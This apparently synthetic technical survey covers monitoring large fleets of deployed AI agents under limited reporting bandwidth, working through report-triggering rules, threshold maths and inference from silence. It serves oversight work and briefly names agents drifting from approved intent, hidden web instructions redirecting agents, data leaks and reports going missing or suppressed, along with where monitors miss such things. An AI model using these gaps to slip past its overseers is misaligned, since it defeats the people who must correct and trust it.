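# Monitoring large fleets of deployed AI agents under limited reporting bandwidth

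## What the overseer of a large fleet needs to know, and what limits it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps with little human direction. One agent might repair software, while another answers customers or runs experiments. A fleet is all the agents that one overseer is responsible for at a given time. The overseer consists of the people and software that receive reports, estimate what the agents are doing and decide whether to step in. When a fleet grows to thousands of agents, nobody can read everything they do, so the overseer has to work from occasional short summaries and estimate the rest. Control engineers, statisticians and network designers have studied similar problems for decades, usually with sensors or machines, but hardly anyone has tested their results on AI agents.

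Agents are harder to monitor than most software because nobody specifies their behaviour in advance. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". His example of the older kind of software is the Kubernetes operator, which keeps a group of servers in a desired condition without human prompting, but follows corrective steps that a developer fixed before it ran. An agent works out its steps as it goes. Foster lists runaway resource use, behaviour redirected by hostile content and long periods of opaque operation among the recurring failures, and he treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention.

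Very large fleets already exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to a September company post reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, an average of about 45 per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds. The figures come from the company and cover a single platform, so they illustrate how large a fleet can get rather than what is typical.

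### Four questions about the fleet

The overseer first needs to know whether each agent is running. *Workstream* (2026) describes a simple check, in which a dashboard for software developers fetches a standard description file from each outside agent and notes whether the agent is available. With a heartbeat, the agent instead sends a small message at fixed intervals, and the overseer treats missing messages as a possible sign of trouble. Neither method proves much about the work, since an agent stuck in a loop can respond to a check as promptly as a healthy one.

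The overseer also needs to know whether an agent is making progress. The *Workstream* dashboard records each interaction's token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes), estimated cost, delay and whether it succeeded. Those records arrive too late if an agent works for a long stretch before it finishes anything. During that stretch, a rising cost could mean either steady work or a runaway loop. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of working time per turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although most turns stayed about as short as before.

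An agent can finish its tasks and still be doing something nobody approved. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, likens an agent that has moved away from its owner's intent to an insider attacker, because both have legitimate access. The guide cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. An agent that makes a decision every 80 seconds would make more than 70,000 decisions in that time.

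An overseer also needs to know how the fleet is changing as a whole. If an update to a shared model makes every agent slightly more willing to skip a confirmation step, no single agent will look odd, and an overseer who examines agents one at a time will pass them all. According to Mint, Anthropic says it designed its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes the company's proposal that AI developers publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag behaviour. Those numbers measure the oversight more than the agents. The rate of flags could stay steady because the fleet has not changed, or because it has changed in a way the monitor cannot recognise.

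An agent's state is the short summary of its condition and behaviour that the overseer wants. It has to be short because of several distinct limits that people tend to call bandwidth.

### Network, storage, computing and attention

Network capacity, or bandwidth in the literal sense, is the amount of data that the link between agent and overseer can carry. There seem to be no public figures for the load that agent monitoring puts on a network, but it can be estimated. If each of 10,000 agents sends a one-kilobyte report every hour, the overseer receives 10 megabytes an hour, or less than 3 kilobytes a second, which is negligible for a data centre. Capacity can be a real limit for an agent on a ship, a drone or a battery-powered instrument, because its link may be slow, metered or down for hours, and every transmission uses power.

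The strongest complaints are about storage. Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, reports a survey by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, in which 57% of organisations spent more on observability (the collection and analysis of data about running systems) than on the infrastructure they were observing. Mann (2026), in an opinion piece titled *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor*, warns that the volume of monitoring data from AI agents could overwhelm budgets and infrastructure. Splunk has a stake in the survey's result, and its figure does not separate the cost of keeping data from the cost of processing it. Still, researchers with nothing to sell have reached a similar view. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls full-content logging expensive at scale and recommends that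 records hold only identifiers, labels, pointers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the content).

Computing power limits how much incoming material software can review. Collecting simple measurements takes little computing. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), it took a median of 674 microseconds per step. For 10,000 agents each taking 45 steps an hour, that is about five minutes of processor time per hour. Judging the material takes more, especially when a second AI model does it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output. These filters once added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis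 only on the small share that looked risky.

The share of a developer's computing that goes to monitoring agents is harder to establish. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. But Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and Mint both describe the same percentages as the share of research computing that went to safety work in general. The broader reading is safer, and it leaves the share for monitoring alone unknown.

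Human attention is the scarcest of the four, at least at Anthropic. Software screens every agent action before it takes effect. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If those figures describe the same pool of transcripts, a human reads about one in every one to two million. The 50 may reflect Anthropic's threshold rather than the most its reviewers could handle. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company, which also suggests that human attention is scarce there.

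In a data centre, human attention is most likely the tightest limit, followed by the cost of storage and automated review, and then, far behind, the network. On remote devices, the network is probably the tightest limit, though this judgement is based on how such devices work, since nobody seems to have measured it for AI agents. Network, storage and computing together determine the reporting budget, which is the number or volume of messages per hour that the overseer can receive, store and process. Human attention must be counted separately because a faster link does not increase it.

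### Full logging, sampling and reporting on change

Full logging keeps all the data that agents produce, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides into traces (complete records of every model call, tool call and change of state), metrics (totals and averages such as cost and success rate) and logs of individual events. A trace records each model call or tool call as a timed step, so an engineer can follow a wrong answer back to the call that produced it, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains for a system of five agents. Each agent in that system writes its own log, so an engineer has to join the logs before following a request from one agent to the next. This is harder between companies because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, different parties hold the data and do not share it. Full logging also fails to show which records matter,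 so evidence of a fault may well be recorded but go unread. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the output of a single coding agent as a wall of text that is expensive to store and impossible to make sense of.

Sampling keeps a fraction of the records and drops the rest. Network engineers have long used it, and Srikumar and Nguyen mention the practice of logging one packet in every thousand. It works well for averages, because a million sampled decisions describe a billion quite accurately, but it misses most rare events. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 decisions in August. A sample of one in a thousand would have caught about 21 of them, and any particular one would have had a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded. Summaries lose detail in a similar way. Shi and van Driel argue in *Observability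 was built for humans. AI agents need something different* that sampling and pre-computed totals discard signals that automated analysis depends on. They work for a database company with a commercial interest in storing those signals, but the statistical point doesn't depend on their argument.

Most reports repeat the one before, so an agent, or software beside it, can report its state only when that state changes. Under the most common rule, send-on-delta, it reports only when the state has changed by more than a set threshold. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a similar method, replacing lines of log text with authenticated records of what changed, but its purpose is to give AI agents less to read when they diagnose a computer system. Reporting on change can greatly reduce the number of reports when little is happening, but the overseer can't see changes smaller than the threshold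 or anything the designers left out of the state. The overseer also can't tell from silence alone whether nothing has changed, the agent has crashed, the message got lost or something suppressed the report.

### Stale knowledge and changed behaviour

Under any of these arrangements, the overseer acts on the last-reported state, the most recent state it has received from an agent, which may no longer be true. If an agent reports normal work at 09:00 and starts copying files unrelated to its task at 10:30, the overseer may still see normal work at 11:00. The age of information, the time since the newest state it holds was generated, is then two hours. The age of incorrect information, the time since the overseer's estimate was last correct, is thirty minutes. The overseer can calculate the age of information from a timestamp, but a report's age does not determine whether it is still true. Because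 the overseer does not know the agent's true state, it has to estimate the age of incorrect information or keep it small by design.

Some platforms make it hard for developers to keep their information current. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, and finds that developers must repeatedly request a log that keeps only the most recent entries. The service has no searchable history and sends no alert when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Developers therefore have no information newer than their last request, and they miss any entries that were added and then dropped between requests.

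Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour away from the behaviour it was approved for, whereas staleness concerns the overseer's knowledge. A single strange action is not drift, nor is a bad hour after which the agent returns to normal. To recognise drift, the overseer needs a record of how the agent behaved at approval and enough later observations to tell a lasting shift from ordinary variation. A slightly careless update to a shared model causes common drift, which affects many agents at once. Common drift is more dangerous than drift in a single agent because thousands of small changes can add up to a large one, but it also leaves traces in every agent the overseer observes.

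### An invented fleet for the worked examples

Real fleets differ too much to support a clean calculation, so the worked examples use an invented one.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents in the fleet | 10,000 |
| State of each agent | One behaviour score, a random walk with variance 1 per hour |
| Reporting budget | 10,000 state reports per hour |
| Direct checks | 100 per hour |

The behaviour score follows a random walk. Each change is as likely to be upward as downward and does not depend on earlier changes, so the score has no tendency to return to where it was. The best forecast of a later score is the current one, but the more time passes, the further the score is likely to have moved.

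Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, and for independent steps the variances add. If X(s) is an agent's score at hour s, then

Var[X(s + t) − X(s)] = t,

so the typical distance after t hours, the standard deviation, is √t. Suppose an agent reports a score of 0 on a fixed schedule and the next reports get lost. The overseer's best guess stays at 0, but the standard deviation of its error is 1 after one hour, 2 after four hours and 5 after twenty-five. If the steps follow a bell curve, the true score lies within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, which after twenty-five hours means anywhere from −10 to 10.

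The reporting budget allows each agent one report an hour on average. At the pace of Anthropic's agents, the fleet would make about 450,000 decisions in that hour, or 45 for every report. The overseer can also start a direct check, which is an inspection of an agent regardless of what it has reported. A hundred checks an hour cover 1% of the fleet, so an overseer who checks agents in strict rotation returns to each one every 100 hours, by which time its score has typically moved by 10. Software would have to carry out nearly all of these checks, because a hundred an hour is 16,800 a week, while only about 50 transcripts a week reach people at Anthropic from a fleet three times the size.

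The model omits several features of real fleets. Its agents' scores change independently, but real agents that share an AI model can all shift on the same day. The scores also change gradually, while a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can make a real agent misbehave within one step. A random walk has no normal level to return to, so drift in the strict sense has to be added as an extra push in one direction. The model counts every agent equally, although Srikumar and Nguyen reasonably want closer watch on an agent that checks loan applications than on one that summarises meetings. It also fixes the size of the fleet, but real agents start and finish all the time, and some hand parts of their work to subagents that run in parallel, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes.

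The boldest simplification is treating behaviour as a single exact score. No such score exists, and present approximations are fragile. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested a monitor calibrated on agents using one small language model, Qwen 2.5, on agents using another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor's ability to tell failing runs from healthy ones was 0.527, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama 3.1, it reached 0.885. An overseer whose fleet changes models would have to recalibrate the monitor before its scores were informative.

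## Choosing what each agent reports and when

An overseer who can receive only one report per agent per hour must decide in advance what it contains. The obvious thing to include is operational status, meaning whether the agent is running, is waiting or has failed. Behavioural measures describe how the agent works: the mix of tools it uses, how often it refuses requests, how many policy flags it draws and what each task costs.

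Status is much easier to report than behavioural measures such as refusal rates. It takes one of a few values, and the current value is usually available from the software around the agent. Behavioural measures are averages over many decisions, so they take time to estimate. Suppose an agent refuses 2% of the time and something doubles that rate. After n decisions, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about √(0.02 × 0.98 / n). The increase of two percentage points reaches twice that size only after about 200 decisions, which takes more than four hours at 45 decisions an hour. Hourly refusal rates would therefore mostly reflect chance.

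Any short summary also loses the order and content of an agent's actions. An agent's tool mix is the same whether it emails a supplier before or after opening the customer database, but only an email sent afterwards can leak the data. Cost per task can stay level while an agent stops running tests and uses the saved tokens for longer explanations.

### A proposed vocabulary for status

Most agent frameworks have their own names for status, so "waiting" may mean several different things across a mixed fleet. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) of the Linux Foundation's Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, proposes a shared vocabulary. Version 0.1, dated 16 October 2026, is a working draft that no standards body has reviewed or endorsed, and the paper reports no measurements from a real deployment.

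ASP describes an agent along five independent dimensions:

| Dimension | What it describes | Some of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is up and has work | idle, busy, paused, crashed |
| Health | Whether something is hampering it | degraded, rate-limited, quota-exhausted |
| Task | How each of its tasks stands | working, awaiting-approval, failed |
| Floor | Its turn in a conversation among agents | requesting-floor, has-floor |
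| Governance | Restrictions and suspected breaches of policy | sandboxed, quarantined, under-review |

Because the dimensions are independent, an agent can be online, degraded, working on a task and waiting to speak all at once. With a single status field, it could report only one of these.

Gosmar and colleagues have agents push a small message to a status server whenever a value changes. They prefer this to polling because a crashed agent can't answer a poll, polls miss changes that happen between them, and traffic multiplies when several observers each poll every agent. The messages must not contain prompts, outputs or user data, so the status server doesn't hold a second copy of sensitive material. For the same reason, a message can give the reason for a change only as a short code with an optional neutral description.

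Because ASP excludes content, it conveys little about behaviour. Its optional metrics cover token counts, cost and error rate, but not refusals or the mix of tools. Suspicious behaviour appears mainly through the governance dimension, after a guardrail (software that screens what an agent does or writes) has detected it. ASP would help an overseer find agents that have stopped or got stuck, but it would rarely reveal an agent that is running normally while doing something nobody approved.

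Volume is another difficulty. ASP requires every agent to send a heartbeat at least once every 300 seconds. The hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents would send 120,000 heartbeats an hour, twelve times its reporting budget, even if no agent changed state. A large fleet would need local relays that receive the heartbeats and forward only state changes, or it could adopt ASP's vocabulary without its messages, which the draft allows.

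### How much a few coarse states can carry

A very small state can also describe behaviour if its designers build it around a particular harm. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) builds one around data leaks. The state records the most sensitive data an agent has touched so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). That makes 60 combinations, which 12 rules reduce to five risk levels, from safe to violated. For example, reading credentials puts an agent at the third level, and it reaches the fifth if it has also used the network in a way it can't undo.

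The researchers ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and recorded 357 runs. They used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent at one risk level moves to another on its next step, separately for four categories of task. Their monitor uses the current risk level and task category to look up the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and raises a flag if that probability is too high. They compared the monitor on the other 72 runs with a keyword filter and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku, which examined each step either alone or with the three latest actions.

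| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Judge, with three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

SafetyDrift's flags came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. On these figures, tracking a handful of coarse states works better than having a model read the actions themselves, but the comparison favors SafetyDrift. A run counts as a violation when the tracked state reaches its top level, whatever the agent actually sent, so an agent that removed every name from a summary before emailing it would still count. SafetyDrift tracks the same quantities that define a violation, while the judges had to decide more broadly whether an action was unsafe.

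Task category alone also predicts most of the violations. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every run except the technical ones, without looking at the agent, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%), which matches the monitor's performance. So the experiment gives no good evidence that the five levels add anything to knowing the task category, or that small states outperform language-model judges in general.

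The design still suits sparse reporting because two of its three parts can only rise. Data sensitivity can increase four times during a task and tool power three times, so together they trigger at most seven reports, however long the task runs. The overseer would have to reset the state for each new task, though, because otherwise an agent that had read credentials and used the network would stay at the top of both scales and have nothing more to report on either.

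### When a probability is enough and when the overseer needs facts

One number from each agent, such as its estimate of the probability that something is wrong, is sometimes all the overseer needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested when this is true. In one task, three language-model agents each saw a reading of a machine's condition from a separate sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all of them saw the result of a shared inspection. The sensors' errors were independent given the machine's true condition, so the overseer could combine the agents' probabilities without losing information by multiplying the odds and correcting for the shared evidence. For example, if three agents start from even odds and each report 70%, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. For two Qwen models, this method gave the exact answer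 in all 32 patterns of readings.

Reporting only probabilities fails when pieces of evidence are informative only in combination. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so the two reports together don't help determine whether the connectors match. In a fuller version of the task, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60. The Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format of the report.

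A fleet can easily have the same problem when one agent copies customer records into a shared folder and another emails the folder's contents to a supplier. If each agent reports only that its own risk is 2%, the leak can't be detected from those two numbers. If each report also includes an identifier for the folder, software can match the two reports. This favours a state made up of operational status, one or two behavioural measures and a few identifiers for the data and destinations involved.

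Nobody can know in advance every fact that will matter, so agents have to report some facts only when the overseer asks. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of service decisions and another the code to look up. With 64 tokens for messages, sending the code first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, against 74 when the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the code. Denser encoding removed that advantage for tables of up to 64 entries, but using a large encoded table took more reasoning. When the larger Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 densely encoded entries, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25. The tasks were synthetic and the models fairly small, so the exact scores may not carry over, but separate probabilities fail in the connector example for a logical reason that doesn't depend on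 the models.

### The reporting rules, step by step

After choosing what state each agent reports, the overseer needs a rule for when to report it. Under the simplest rule, software running alongside the agent sends the agent's current state at fixed intervals, regardless of what the agent has done since the last report.

Most of the alternatives compare the current state with a reference value that both sides know. Schmitt and Noack (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Innovation-based Stochastic and Deterministic Event Triggers*, write the comparison as

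z = y − c,

where y is the current measurement and c is the reference.

Under send-on-delta, the agent's software compares the current state with the last-reported state after each step. It sends the current state only when the size of the difference exceeds the reporting threshold δ. The agent and the monitor then both use that state as the new reference.

A refinement of send-on-delta compares the agent's state with a prediction instead of the last reported state. The agent and overseer use the same model to predict the state from the last report, and the agent reports only when its actual state differs from the prediction by more than δ. This saves messages when changes are regular. Suppose an agent's score follows a random walk plus a steady upward trend of 3 an hour. Send-on-delta with δ = 1 would send about three reports an hour, most of them confirming the trend, while a rule that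 predicts the trend would send one. But the overseer must then monitor its own predictions, because an agent that gets worse exactly as predicted will send no reports.

Random triggering makes the decision by lot. At each step the agent sends with probability

1 − exp(−z² / 2Z),

where Z sets the scale. With Z = 1, a change of 0.5 has a 12% chance of triggering a report at each step, a change of 1 has a 39% chance and a change of 2 has an 86% chance. The randomness makes it simpler to calculate the most likely state during a silence, and it can also keep small errors from adding up across a fleet.

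Any of these rules can include a maximum time between reports, so that an agent does not go unobserved for a whole day just because nothing has changed.

Size thresholds don't work for states such as "running" or "failed", so the threshold applies to how long the overseer's belief has been wrong. Cosandal, Ulukus and Akar (2026), in *Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation*, study a source that reports once this time, called the age of incorrect information, passes a threshold. Waiting saves a message whenever the state returns by itself to what the overseer believes, as when an agent pauses for twenty seconds on a slow tool and then carries on. The threshold should depend on the overseer's current belief, since wrongly believing that an agent is healthy usually does more harm than wrongly believing it has failed. The method assumes that the source always knows the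 overseer's belief, which stops being true once a message is lost. It also assumes that something can still send the report, so if an agent crashes, software running alongside it has to send it.

### Comparing the rules on the invented fleet

In the hypothetical fleet, each agent's behaviour score follows a random walk whose variance grows by σ² = 1 per hour. The overseer uses the last reported score as its estimate, and the mean squared error is the average squared difference between that estimate and the true score.

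With hourly reports, the variance of the error rises linearly from 0 just after a report to 1 just before the next, so it averages 1/2.

For send-on-delta, let e be the difference between the current score and the last-reported one. In a short time dt, e² grows by σ²dt on average. It starts at 0 and reaches δ² when the agent reports, so

mean interval between reports = δ² / σ².

With δ = 1, that is one hour, and the fleet uses exactly its budget of 10,000 reports an hour. To find the error, follow e⁴. It grows on average by 6σ²e²dt in a short time and climbs from 0 to δ⁴ between reports, so the squared error accumulated between two reports averages δ⁴ / 6σ². Dividing by the mean interval gives

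mean squared error = δ² / 6.

With δ = 1, the error is 1/6, a third of the hourly schedule's error for the same number of messages. The control engineers Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson found the same factor of three for a controlled random walk around 2000. The overseer could instead reduce traffic by setting δ² = 3, which brings the error back to 1/2 with each agent reporting only once every three hours.

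Random triggering falls in between. If the chance of a report in a short time dt is k·e²·dt, a standard formula for random walks gives k ≈ 3.44 for an average of one report an hour. That reporting rate equals k times the average of e², so the mean squared error is 1/3.44, or about 0.29.

| Rule, at one report per agent per hour on average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 0.50 |
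| Random triggering | 0.29 |
| Send-on-delta, δ = 1 | 0.17 |

An overseer looking for trouble may care more about how many agents have large errors than about the average error. Under the hourly schedule, about 1,500 agents (15% of the fleet) differ from their last-reported scores by more than 1 at any given moment. Under send-on-delta, none do, as long as messages arrive and the software checks the scores often enough. In practice, each score moves in steps and slightly overshoots the threshold, so agents send fewer reports than the formula predicts. With 45 steps an hour and step sizes that follow a bell curve, they would send about 15% fewer.

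Limiting how long an agent can stay silent adds little traffic if the limit is long. Under send-on-delta with δ = 1, fewer than 1% of silences last four hours, so a four-hour limit adds less than 1% to the traffic. A two-hour limit adds about 10%.

### Where the threefold gain runs out

In 2011 Gabriel Lipsa and Nuno Martins studied a single quantity that follows a known linear rule with bell-shaped disturbances, with a fixed penalty for each message. They proved that no scheme does better than a symmetric threshold combined with an estimate that carries the last report forward. In *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015), Trimpe reviews earlier work and reports that the best threshold typically changes over time when the task has a fixed end, and stays constant when it runs indefinitely. Schmitt and Noack cite a proof that, for a single linear quantity, some threshold rule beats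 any given random one. Their simulations of a moving object, with 500 runs of 500 steps, were consistent with this.

AI agents may break each of those conditions. The proof assumes that disturbances are mostly small and equally likely in both directions, but a hidden instruction can change an agent's behaviour abruptly, and probably for the worse. Send-on-delta still reports a large jump at once, while an hourly schedule takes half an hour on average. However, the formulas no longer hold. If a score barely moves for days and then jumps by 5, thresholds of 1 and 4 produce the same reports, so the lower one uses no extra bandwidth. A symmetric threshold is also hard to justify when only one direction is dangerous.

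A state with several measures does worse even if everything else holds. Suppose the state contains n independent measures, each a random walk like the behaviour score, and the agent sends all of them whenever their combined distance from the last report passes a threshold. Repeating the derivation for one report an hour gives a mean squared error of n / (2(n + 2)) per measure. The hourly schedule still gives 1/2, so

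gain over fixed intervals = 1 + 2/n.

Reporting on change rather than on a fixed schedule gives a threefold gain for one measure, twofold for two and 1.2-fold for ten. With ten measures, something is nearly always changing, so reports triggered by a threshold are little more informative than scheduled ones. An overseer who wants this gain therefore has good reason to track few measures.

An agent's dynamics are also unknown and can shift. If σ doubles, send-on-delta with an unchanged threshold keeps its error at δ²/6 but sends four times as many reports. With a fixed schedule, the number of reports stays the same and the error quadruples. A fleet on send-on-delta is therefore most likely to exceed its reporting budget when its agents become erratic.

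### Setting thresholds when agents share a budget

A badly chosen threshold can lose most of the possible savings in bandwidth. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulated teams of four agents cooperating on a small grid over unreliable links. Agents using its event-triggered rule still transmitted in roughly 60 to 80% of steps. The rule sent a message whenever the size of the current observation exceeded 0.5, regardless of how much the observation had changed since the last message. In two of the three tasks, each message marked a target with a single 1 among zeros, so its size always exceeded the threshold, even when the target hadn't changed. These were simple agents without language models, but fleet operators could easily make the same mistake, for instance by having agents report whenever their cost per task is high when the useful signal is a change in cost.

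A threshold on the right quantity can also be too small. In the invented fleet, each agent makes 45 decisions an hour, and its behaviour score typically moves by 0.15 per decision. With δ = 0.1, an agent would report after about half of its decisions, and the fleet would send more than 200,000 reports an hour.

When agents differ, giving all of them the same threshold is wasteful. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 agents are volatile, with σ = 4, and the rest have σ = 1. A common threshold that meets the budget has δ² = 2.5, and the mean squared error is 0.42. Letting every agent report once an hour on average, each with a threshold to match, also gives 0.42. To do better, the overseer can minimise the total error subject to the budget. If agent i has weight wᵢ, according to how much the overseer cares about errors in its score, the solution is

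δᵢ² proportional to σᵢ / √wᵢ.

With equal weights, the calm agents get δ² = 1.3 and the volatile ones δ² = 5.2. The volatile agents then report four times as often as the calm ones, rather than sixteen times as often, as they would with a common threshold. The average error falls by a third, to 0.28, for the same 10,000 messages.

This saving leaves the volatile agents with a larger error, now 0.87, compared with 0.22 for the others. That may be the wrong outcome if volatility is itself a warning sign. The overseer can correct it by changing the weights. For example, if the 1,000 volatile agents handle loan applications and the overseer gives them sixteen times the weight, the formula returns to the common threshold of δ² = 2.5. The overseer has to choose the weights by making a judgement about harm, since no formula supplies them.

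The same optimum can also be expressed as a penalty per message. In *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (Trimpe, 2016), each sensor sends when the expected reduction in squared error is at least the communication penalty. This needs no central coordination, because each sensor can apply the rule using only its own error and the penalty. But the rule accounts for only one step ahead. On a random walk it gives every agent the same threshold, regardless of volatility, because it leaves out how quickly a volatile agent will make the new report obsolete. In the mixed fleet, this again gives an error of 0.42. Looking further ahead gives the better thresholds, δᵢ⁴ = 6λσᵢ² / wᵢ, where λ is the penalty per message.

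A price on transmissions controls average traffic but doesn't limit traffic at any particular moment. *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints* (Hashemi and Maity, 2026) adds a hard cap on how many agents can transmit at each step. In the simpler of its two methods, each agent scores its transmission by the expected benefit minus the price, and a scheduler gives the available slots to the highest positive scores. In simulations, this came close to a full optimisation with far less computing. The method suits a fleet poorly when each agent's state is small, because the message containing the score would be as large as the report itself. It would make more sense for large reports, such as those with a transcript attached.

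Capacity also has to be available when the reports arrive. Trimpe points out that under an ordinary threshold rule, a sensor decides whether to send at the last moment. The network therefore has to keep a slot free for a message that may not come, and sending fewer messages on average doesn't make that slot available to other senders. He proposes self-triggering, in which each report includes the time of the next one, and predictive triggering, in which the sensor keeps monitoring the state but decides on each transmission a fixed time in advance.

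On the invented fleet, self-triggering gives up the whole gain. Nothing in the current score helps to predict how soon a random walk will wander off, so every agent would announce a report in an hour's time, and the error would return to 1/2. Predictive triggering gives up only part. If agents commit M hours ahead and still average one report an hour, the mean squared error is

1/6 + 2M/3 − M²/3.

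The figure rises from 0.17 to 0.23 with six minutes' notice and to 0.31 with fifteen. That increase could be worth accepting on a ship's metered link. In a data centre, a short queue serves the same purpose with a smaller penalty.

A queue is enough while agents change independently, because the invented fleet's hourly total would then usually stay within a hundred or so of 10,000. But it is not enough when the agents drift together. With δ = 1, a score can be almost 1 away from its last report in either direction, so if an update to a shared model suddenly moves every score by more than 2, all 10,000 agents report at once, on top of the usual traffic. The overseer can respond by broadcasting a higher price, which raises every threshold. A 10% increase in δ eventually cuts traffic by about 17%. Before raising the price, the overseer should keep the first few hundred reports from the burst,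 since they show how the fleet has changed.

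## Working out an agent's state from its silence

Under send-on-delta, most agents are silent at any given moment. An agent may be silent because little has changed, because a report got lost, or because the agent or the software that reports for it has stopped. Standard monitoring tools don't distinguish between these causes. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a missing record in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting data about running software, may mean that nothing happened, that sampling dropped the record, or that the agent died. Each monitoring product has its own rules for when to treat a gap as a failure.

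The overseer can learn a lot from an agent's silence if it knows how agents report and how often they fail. The calculations in this section use the invented fleet with δ = 1, so each of the 10,000 agents sends about one report an hour.

### What silence reveals when every report arrives

Suppose first that no agent fails and no report gets lost. A silent agent's score must then be within δ of its last-reported score, because otherwise the agent would have reported. An estimator, the software that works out each agent's likely state, can start with all the probability on the last-reported score. At each silent step, it spreads the probability outwards according to the random walk, removes whatever is past the threshold, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

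Removing those possibilities holds the uncertainty down. Scores near the threshold soon cross it and trigger a report, so the agents that stay silent are mostly those whose scores have stayed near the middle. After about half an hour, the probability of a difference x from the last report settles into a fixed shape, proportional to cos(πx / 2δ), with

variance = δ²(1 − 8/π²) ≈ 0.19δ².

With δ = 1, the variance is 0.19 after one silent hour and still 0.19 after ten. If the software compares scores only after each decision, the variance is nearer 0.22. An estimator that ignores silence adds 1 to the variance every hour. After five hours its variance is 5, so it would treat a score 4 away from the last report as quite possible, although the agent would have reported long before its score moved that far.

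Both estimators give the last-reported score as their best guess, but they assign it different levels of uncertainty. An overseer who doesn't treat silence as evidence would be much less certain about an agent that has been silent for five hours than about one silent for an hour, and might waste direct checks on the first. Trimpe notes that a missing update carries information when communication is perfect, but he ignores that information to keep his estimator simple.

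Random triggering makes silence weaker evidence, because an agent can stay silent by chance after a large change. When both schemes average one report an hour, the variance during a long silence settles at 0.38 under random triggering, twice its value under send-on-delta.

### Simulated gains and the risk of overconfidence

Engineers have used simulations of physical systems to measure how useful silence is for estimating a system's state. *Microgrid Optimal State Estimation Over IoT Wireless Sensor Networks With Event-Based Measurements* (Alavi, Javadipour and Mehran, 2019) studies a microgrid, a small power system that can run independently of the main grid. It adapts the Kalman filter, a standard method that combines predictions with noisy measurements and weights each by its uncertainty. When a sensor is silent, the adapted filter reuses its last reported value as a less reliable measurement.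 It adds (2δ)²/12 to the noise variance, which is the variance of a value equally likely to lie anywhere within δ of the last report.

In a 40-second simulation in which the two sensors sent 34 and 84 reports, Alavi and colleagues found considerably lower errors than with an ordinary Kalman filter. The improvement can't all be attributed to the use of silence, because their method also reconstructs the signal between reports and corrects the measurements when the reconstruction doesn't match the filter's output. They tested the method on only one simulated system.

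Their filter would also be risky in a fleet because it reuses the old value at every update, as if each silent moment were an independent measurement. An agent that was within the threshold 80 seconds ago is very likely still within it, so the second silence adds little information to the first. If the invented fleet used this filter after every decision, the calculated variance would settle at 0.08, less than half the correct figure, and the overseer would be too confident in its estimate of the fleet's state.

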